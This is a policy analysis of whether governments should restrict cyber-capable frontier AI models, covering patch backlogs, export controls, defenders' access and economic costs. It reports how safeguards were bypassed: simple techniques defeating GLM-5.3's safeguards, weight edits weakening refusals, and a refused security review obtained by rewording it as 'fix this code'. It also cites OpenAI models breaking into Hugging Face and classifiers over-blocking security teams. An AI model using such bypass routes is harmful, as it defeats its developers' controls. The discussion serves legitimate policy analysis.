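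Safeguards do not close this gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The Anthropic researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and it could still do most of its normal tasks. Licence terms do not close the gap either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with developers opening a model further only as evidence of its safety builds up.

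Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step of this kind, and the company used the time to warn organisations about flaws. But two weeks is short compared with the patch gap that WannaCry exploited.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai nevertheless defended open release at the launch of GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have advanced defensive tools too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, has argued since 2025 that the United States should invest in strong open models of its own. He worries that researchers and companies will keep using open models whatever the US government prefers, and will build on Chinese ones if there are no good American ones.

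National law also has limited power to address that concern, because GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from China. Congress could forbid American developers to publish weights, but the most capable open models would remain available. It could also forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, but this would affect law-abiding users, while criminals could still download copies from elsewhere. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review does not so far appear to cover open models.

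Anthropic's proposals avoid part of this problem by restricting inputs that Chinese developers need, such as chips. Mishcon de Reya considers control of computing power the only option governments can realistically enforce, because chips are physical, scarce and traceable. Unlike limits on customers, chip limits would slow independent development, but they would take years to work and could not recall GLM-5.3. The firm also shares David Sacks's worry about the cost of compulsory tests for small developers.

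China's government is best placed to stop the next Chinese open-weight release. American restrictions therefore stay effective for longer if Beijing shares the concern, and its draft export ban suggests that it may. Just Security predicted in the spring that models like Mythos would give China more reason to negotiate over AI security. Those models also gave Chinese developers more reason to catch up, and GLM-5.3 came out before any agreement.

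Some American officials would rather rely on a bigger lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. It is similarly unclear how long a restriction needs to delay attackers. A government that wants a lag long enough to be useful should be able to name the work that has to be finished in that time.

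### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so the foreign version had about a trillion possible keys and the American one about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

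Strong encryption spread abroad from the start despite the US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon reached other countries. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote and sold their own strong encryption. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a message protected by the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's export version in eight days. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

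The weakened versions left a shared flaw in software around the world for 15 years after the government dropped the restriction. Many servers kept supporting them long after anyone needed to, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them, an attack known as FREAK.

Critics of AI restriction can fairly point to several parallels with encryption export controls. In both cases, the software costs nothing to copy, capable producers exist abroad, and the general public gets a weaker version. The comparison fits open-weight models best. A government that tried to stop people from passing on GLM-5.3 would face much the same difficulty as the officials who tried to stop the spread of PGP.

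The comparison with encryption is much weaker for closed models. One person could write PGP from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that far fewer organisations can do it. Foreign customers also needed a copy of an encryption program to use it, and could then keep it or pass it on. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, and the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did within a day in June.

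The encryption controls also had a different purpose. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the controls kept foreigners' protection weak partly so that American agencies could keep reading their messages. Restrictions on frontier models are meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers, though they also deny a defensive tool to everyone without approval. The encryption controls had to last many years to be useful to those agencies, while a restriction on a hacking model could succeed by lasting a few months, if the owners of vulnerable systems fixed them in that time.

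## What restriction does to defenders

Restricting a frontier model also keeps it from people who would have used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The loss of that work is the most direct harm to weigh under premise 5, the claim that the time a restriction gains outweighs the harm it does.

The size of the loss depends on who the defenders are. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of technology and security, defines the balance for a particular attacker and a particular defender, by comparing the value each side gets from its efforts with what it spends on them. Those costs depend mostly on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. Slayton rejects general claims such as the common one that cyberspace favours attackers because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close all of them.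 Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost its makers far more than it cost Iran.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's software contains 20 serious flaws, and that finding each one costs $50,000 in expert time, or $1,000 with a frontier model. With $100,000, the bank can find two flaws without the model or all 20 with it. The attacker's costs fall by the same proportion, but once the bank has fixed all 20 flaws, the attacker has none left to find. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, adds that the bank can scan its own source code, which outsiders usually cannot see. But if the attacker has a good open-weight model while the bank waits for approval to use the frontier model, the attacker pays $1,000 per flaw and the bank still pays $50,000.

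Other defenders have less of an advantage. Attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital usually cannot read or change the code of the software it buys. The example also depends on the bank being able to fix flaws as easily as it finds them. In 2026, flaws in much important software were far harder to fix than to find.

### What vetted defenders found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that, in about a month of using Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox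 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000 because Anthropic and its partners keep the details secret until users have had time to patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to being told to trust the company and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The Firefox result is better evidence because Mozilla shipped the fixes. It also counts against Schneier's denial, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

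European agencies have had smaller successes with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish incident response team, found six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed. In a review that used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects, maintainers had confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they had assessed.

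### From a finding to an installed patch

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and publishes how far its findings have got. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Step | Number of flaws | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| A model suggests a flaw | 37,966 | Very little |
| An outside security firm checks it | 6,376 checked, 6,009 genuine | Specialists reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is |
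| The maintainer receives a report | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly from Anthropic | Someone looks for existing fixes and writes the report |
| The maintainer responds | 3,635 | Maintainers have many other reports to read |
| The maintainer releases a patch | 629 | Someone writes and tests the change |
| Users install the patch | Unknown | Owners test the update and schedule it |

Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. The outside firms had checked only about one finding in six, and Anthropic concedes that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Someone else may find a flaw in the meantime. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those delays did no harm, but an attacker could have found the flaws first.

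The next delay is in writing the patch. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By industry convention, maintainers have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. If they release a patch sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that users can install it, though nobody counts how many do.

Anthropic's records give two different counts of fixed flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws one by one, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own total is 629, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that this includes fixes from maintainers who never answered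 the company's report.

The choice of record matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. Over about the same period, Anthropic's own total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The share of reported flaws with a patch also grew, from about 6 per cent (97 of 1,596) on 22 May to about 12 per cent by November. The May figures were relayed by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security.

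Repairs are continuing, but slowly. Maintainers fixed 208 flaws in two months. At that rate, they would need about three and a half years to fix the other 4,458 already reported to them. Some of those will turn out to be false alarms or not worth fixing, but new reports keep arriving.

Poor reports take up maintainers' scarce time just as good ones do. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but most reports reached maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl published, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws, which makes it hard for volunteers to decide what to fix first. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude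 had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way.

VulnCheck also doubts how dangerous these flaws are, because attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published ones that it credits to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the usual rate of 1.4 per cent. But exploitation would also be low if owners installed the fixes before attackers learned of the flaws. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it too has a commercial interest in this debate.

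OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, tries to reduce maintainers' work by sending them finished patches. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce the flaws, remove duplicates and test the changes. By 25 October they had 1,995 findings and had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). Trail of Bits examined just over 130 accepted changes and found that they introduced 21 new faults, none of which broke a security protection. Andrew Bailey's worry about hurried patching therefore applies here, though on a small scale.

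The backlog weakens the objection that restriction deprives defenders of a useful tool. If maintainers cannot keep up with the flaws they already know about, giving a frontier model to thousands more people looking for flaws would mostly add to the backlog. The objection is stronger for organisations that own their code and can change it without asking anyone. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. But those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so their success also shows how much defenders can do without a restricted model.

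### The open letter of June 2026

On 14 June, two days after the US export order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a group of security leaders published a letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the group. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). When SC Media counted 126 signatories, they included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The heads of Sophos and VulnCheck signed, as did the founder of Google's main programme for testing open-source software and a former AI official at the National Security Agency.

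The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the jailbreak that prompted the order had only let users review code for security problems, which other models could also do, including a Chinese open-weight one. By their reasoning, the order deprived defenders of good tools without hindering attackers. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evidence and a transparent, democratic process.

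Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and also signed, had read the research paper that alarmed the government. According to her account in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their request for a security review. When they instead told the models to "fix this code", they got answers that they could turn, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that tested the patches.

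Moussouris argued that a developer could not block this without making the model worse at fixing bugs. A test of a security patch has to trigger the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the new one, so anyone who gets the test also gets a demonstration of the flaw. Stamos made a similar point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and added that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

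This account relies on one outside reader, whom Anthropic had asked for an assessment. But it fits Anthropic's later finding that much weaker models could reproduce the behaviour.

The letter's claims are harder to reconcile. If the models were not uniquely good, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 and lost little. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, called the statements contradictory and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The signatories could answer that the behaviour in the paper was ordinary but the models as a whole were better than their rivals. Even so, Fable 5 was already refusing most security requests, so most security teams mainly lost a very good programming assistant, while the few partners with Mythos 5 lost much more.

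The government's best argument for a pause rests on its plan for defence. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the White House wanted American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. Then it reportedly learned that unauthorised people had reached restricted models, and that users could sometimes get round the safeguards on public ones. If attackers were already using the same models, the plan was failing, and a pause would at least stop them while officials found out how bad the problem was.

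Ferren thinks the pause risked wasting the opportunity it was meant to protect. Adversaries will eventually get such models, Ferren argues, so the United States should give the models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also gain access. Fable 5's 19 days offline were a real but limited loss, using up about 9 to 16 per cent of a head start of four to seven months.

Stamos feared a more lasting effect, that American developers would stop building models that could do defensive research. This had not happened by November, when OpenAI gave selected customers a new security model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had spent $1.2 million using the model to search the Linux kernel for flaws and had prepared patches for 948 possible ones.

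### False alarms

A developer's own safeguards can shut out defenders without a government order. A classifier with a wide safety margin hurts security teams most, because they routinely ask about flaws, exploits and malicious code. Suppose security teams send 1 per cent of a model's harmless requests, and the classifier blocks all of those but no other harmless ones. The developer would measure a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent, even though security teams could not use the model at all.

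Anthropic conceded much of this in June. It had expected Fable 5's wide margin to frustrate users, and accepted this so that it could release the model's other abilities to everyone. The classifier it added after the export order also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the restriction also affected programmers who do not work in security but fix many of the world's software flaws as part of their jobs.

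When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face's responders asked a commercial frontier model for help, but its safeguards blocked them. Investigators have to give a model the attacker's commands, which a classifier can flag as an attack in progress. The responders instead investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own computers. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, concludes that safeguards and restrictions mainly hinder defenders.

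The case shows that a false alarm can come when responders urgently need help. But an open model worked instead, so the safeguards delayed the responders somewhat without changing the outcome. A developer could also avoid the problem by approving incident response teams in advance, provided that companies apply early enough.

### Who gets access

Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 by June. The R Street Institute complains that Anthropic favoured large, well-known companies, and that many of the same companies were on OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most small firms, hospitals and volunteer maintainers were on neither list.

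Jaya Baloo, the security chief of Aisle, a start-up that uses AI to find and fix flaws, thinks restricting access widens the existing gap between large and small companies. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo argues that a large company refused access can hire more people, while a small one has no substitute. Baloo accepts that restriction can slow the spread of attack skills to less expert people, but would judge any security tool by whether it helps defenders more than attackers overall.

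In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. Many have avoided attack because attackers did not think them worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough to make these organisations worth attacking, and to let attackers build exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. A small hospital, for example, would then have to patch faster than the best companies do today.

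The strongest argument for Glasswing's choice of participants is that a flaw fixed in shared software protects everyone who updates. A hospital could benefit from Mozilla's 271 fixes by updating Firefox, without having access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. One patch by wolfSSL's maintainers did more for small organisations than many separate subscriptions to the model would have. If a developer can admit only 50 organisations, it should therefore choose those whose code the most people run, and many of those are large.

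This defence does not cover software that only one organisation uses, or a badly configured network. It also fails for organisations that do not update, and can leave them worse off, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. If 1,000 hospitals run the same program and 900 install a patch within a month, those 900 are safe from that flaw, but the other 100 are in more danger than before anyone found it. More access to a frontier model would do little for those 100, which need someone to install updates and replace old machines.

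### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

Security researchers distrust export controls on hacking tools partly because of rules on "intrusion software" added in December 2013 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. The countries wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to evade or defeat a computer's protections and then take data or run outside instructions. The controls applied to tools for creating or operating such software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

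That definition covers both a spy's implant and the demonstration exploit that a researcher sends to a software company. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to discuss flaws with its own staff and researchers abroad. The same year, legal complications led HP to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers win prizes for reporting new flaws.

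The department dropped its draft and went back to negotiate. Moussouris was one of the technical experts in the American delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States put its version of the rules into force in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

Baloo cites Wassenaar and the encryption controls of the 1990s as warnings about frontier AI. Wassenaar closely resembles the June order, since both used export law, treated foreign colleagues as a risk, and covered defensive work that looks like an attack. But there is less evidence of harm than critics sometimes imply, because the United States never enforced the 2015 draft. Most of the damage was predicted rather than observed, and the cancelled sponsorship is one of few concrete cases.

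The revision is a useful model for AI restrictions because it protected specific defensive activities. An export order on a frontier model could likewise exempt vulnerability reporting and incident response. Lawmakers would have to include this exemption from the start, because negotiators took four years to write the one in the revision, far longer than any estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

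### Ways to widen access

Developers can admit more defenders by checking more of them. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also planned to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. A security contractor, for example, can run the model for many hospitals that lack the staff to do so, and the developer has to vet only the contractor. But attackers who broke into the contractor might reach all of its clients.

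Another method is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that lets business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. When the code is private, this avoids much of the trade-off between helping defenders and helping attackers. It works less well for open-source code, because an attacker could submit a copy of a public program and learn where its flaws are, though they would still have to build the exploit without the model's help.

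Price can also exclude small organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* promises $1 billion of subsidised access over about six months to defenders with few resources, starting with American operators of essential services such as water and electricity.

OpenAI's most recent proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, argues that defenders have a brief advantage before strong attack skills become widely available. It says they need both advanced models and help with much older problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and too little money for maintenance and recovery. It proposes that governments require AI developers, the companies that host models and the organisations that use them to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would gain customers from wider access, but the proposal also asks for rules that would bind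 OpenAI, and it cites the company's own failure in the Hugging Face incident as a reason for them.

Of these measures, money for maintenance would reduce the backlog most, but AI developers have offered little of it so far. By August, Anthropic had committed up to $135 million in model usage credits to Glasswing and open-source security, but only $4 million in direct donations. OpenAI's $1 billion is also a subsidy for using its models. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but not for the maintainer who has to review it or the technician a water company needs to install it.

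## What restriction costs innovation, trade and competition

Most people who use a frontier model have nothing to do with computer security, but a restriction means they also lose the model's help while it is unavailable. Developers may invest less if they cannot predict what a government will allow. Foreign customers may move to suppliers that seem more dependable, and established companies may face fewer rivals. All four effects count against restriction under premise 5. Estimates are scarce, and nobody seems to have published a total.

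### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The shutdown of June 2026 is the best case for measuring lost use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is the number of people who could use the model, and many of them will hardly have noticed its absence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses had built the suspended models into their production work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. No one has published a count of these businesses.

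A rough upper limit on Anthropic's own loss is $2.4 billion, which is about 19 days of its total sales at the time, based on the annual revenue of nearly $47 billion reported in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The real loss was probably a small fraction of that, because the order removed only two models, both three days old, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue for May 2027 at about $93 billion, partly because the company's fast-growing coding tool ran on models the order didn't affect.

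Anthropic's growth did slow afterwards, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But the shutdown ended on the first day of the third quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to strong competition from OpenAI, several unpopular Claude models and the rules on customer data that came with Fable 5. To guard against misuse, those rules let Anthropic keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that this "carries real costs". A law firm with confidential files, for example, might refuse such terms.

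Revenue also leaves out what customers lose. If a company pays $1,000 for work that would otherwise cost it $5,000, losing the model costs the developer $1,000 in revenue and the customer $4,000 in savings. If the customer can fall back on a slightly weaker model, both lose much less. Nobody has published an estimate of what customers lost in June.

### Blocking one ability and keeping the rest

This cost can be large because a frontier model is general-purpose, so a government that withholds one because of its hacking ability also withholds its other uses. A model that can write an exploit can also translate contracts and repair accounting software. Dataconomy reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate more than 50 million lines of code in one day. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable 5 scored 80.3 per cent, compared with 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8.

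Fable 5's classifiers screen for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology, and in early use at least 95 per cent of sessions never triggered them, according to SecurityWeek. Withholding the whole model would have stopped at least 19 ordinary sessions for every one that triggered a classifier. Some of the flagged sessions were also harmless because, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*, Anthropic had tuned the classifiers conservatively. But a single session that led to an attack on a payment system could outweigh a very large number of ordinary ones.

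Anthropic designed the release of Fable 5 to avoid most of this loss. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the system sends certain kinds of request, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to Opus 4.8 and answers the rest with the new model. Ordinary customers therefore got the new model for most work. Security teams lost the most, because their cybersecurity requests went to a model with weaker hacking skills. Opus 4.8 scored 40 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

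The export order of 12 June applied to the whole model, which defeated the design of blocking only particular functions. After a report that someone had bypassed the block on one function, users lost all the others. Officials could have asked for a wider block on security requests while they investigated, which would have left most customers' work unaffected, although they could argue that a partial restriction is worthless once someone has bypassed it.

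Anthropic later tried a different method, leaving cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The model still falls back to Opus 4.8 for some requests, though less often than Fable 5 does. The need for any fallback suggests that leaving out these tasks reduces a model's hacking skill without eliminating it, because the skill also comes with general coding ability.

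### Investment under unpredictable rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer borrows $2.4 billion to train a model that will earn $500 million a month for six months, until a better one replaces it. Without restrictions, the model earns $3 billion. If a published rule delays its release by a month and the replacement still arrives on the original date, the model earns $2.5 billion, and the developer can still repay the loan.

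Now suppose there is no rule, but there is a one in six chance that the government will block the model for the whole six months. Expected revenue is again $2.5 billion, but one time in six the model earns nothing and the lender may lose everything. A lender would want a much higher interest rate to take that risk, or would refuse the loan. Unpredictability therefore adds a financial cost beyond that of the delay.

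Many commentators thought the US government had created this kind of uncertainty. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift towards "ad hoc government control", and The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls the administration's efforts "a mess". An analyst in Fortune (2026) predicted a "chilling effect", in which OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model.

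The evidence for a large effect is weak. Hogue-Spears reports in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that OpenAI put GPT-5.6 into a limited preview on 26 June, at the government's request, and released it broadly 13 days later, on 9 July. The order led FutureSearch to consider bad outcomes for Anthropic more likely. Its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by 21 May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 per cent. Its low-end estimate of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. FutureSearch's central forecasts barely moved, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

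Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists a repeat of the June restrictions as a risk.

Spending across the industry stayed very high. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at roughly $725 billion, but nobody can observe how much higher it would have been without the order. Anthropic's experience also says little about how smaller companies would cope, because by Mowshowitz's account it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of the year. A start-up with only a few months of cash might not survive losing its only product for 19 days. If the episode deterred people from founding such companies, that loss would not appear in any statistics.

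A ban by nationality can slow research more directly. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until the government exempted them two weeks later. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Some of them have since become American citizens, so the order would have shut out a smaller share. But a company would still struggle to maintain a model that many of its engineers are not allowed to work on.

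### What allied governments said

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". According to Newsday (2026), he said it was a "good thing" that American officials took the danger seriously, but called their response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. Britain asked for an exemption, but DW reports that it did not get one. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks on a scheme that would give "trusted partners" abroad access to advanced models.

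Others drew the same lesson about dependence. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said that the rules could change overnight and that sovereignty meant being able to carry on when they did, according to Capital's *Miza crește la nivel european*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the cut-off as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* reports that the telecoms company Orange wanted an AI service that nobody could switch off "on a whim".

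The economic argument behind these reactions is that a customer comparing two models will consider the risk of losing access to one of them. Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, describes a choice between the best models, which Washington can take away, and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, which are a step behind. The Peterson Institute's *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (2026) argues that improvised American controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw on that article, add that each use of such controls makes customers quicker to leave. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, considers a boost to foreign competitors the episode's most likely result.

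Competitors saw an opportunity in the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The order may have prompted the advertising, but it cannot explain why Z.ai built GLM-5.2, because a model of that size takes months to train.

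It is much harder to find customers who left, and nobody appears to have counted the contracts that American developers lost. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, in which 43 per cent of British organisations said that cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. It also points out that Europe has few credible alternatives. Some of the political response began before the order, since the European Commission had presented its plans for technological independence about a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, relaying a Politico report.

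### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski expect dependent states to react as they did to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, China and Russia between them spent tens of billions of dollars on systems of their own: Galileo, BeiDou and a restored GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because the technology belongs to private companies with duties to shareholders as well as to a government.

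The comparison with GPS is strongest on trust. Europe went ahead with Galileo even though the United States was an ally and had stopped degrading the GPS signal. Lifting the June order after 18 days is therefore unlikely to have convinced other governments that there won't be another.

The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker on cost, because a navigation satellite does much the same job for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a government that paid for one competitive model would have to pay about 12 times as much to replace it two years later. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such work. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no other state can keep up alone.

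Cheaper forms of independence are possible. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models for its government and essential services for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These models would be an emergency fallback, much less capable than frontier models. Europe had no such option with GPS, because there was no free, slightly older satellite system that it could run itself.

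GPS is also a poor guide to lost sales. Its signal is free, so the United States lost no revenue when Galileo began to offer services in 2016. Ordinary phones now use both systems together. If AI follows the same course, other countries will spend a lot on duplicates while still using American models. Some of their money will also go to American suppliers. In an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 per cent of the national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The chipmakers might gain overall, while companies that sell access to models would bear most of the loss.

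### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs said the trend was a security risk and would take years to reverse. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

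The dates do not fit well with the explanation that American customers were leaving unreliable American suppliers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, had already named the same three users in mid-July. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By 1 July 2026, the share was about 61 per cent among the most used models. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the June order.

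Price explains more of the demand for Chinese models. The House chairs themselves reported that companies chose them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed 13 per cent of text traffic in April and more than half in August. The order came between those months, but so did the releases of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and two monthly figures are not enough to separate their effects. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending on the platform. Developers seem to have moved much of their routine text to cheap models while still paying for Claude where quality mattered.

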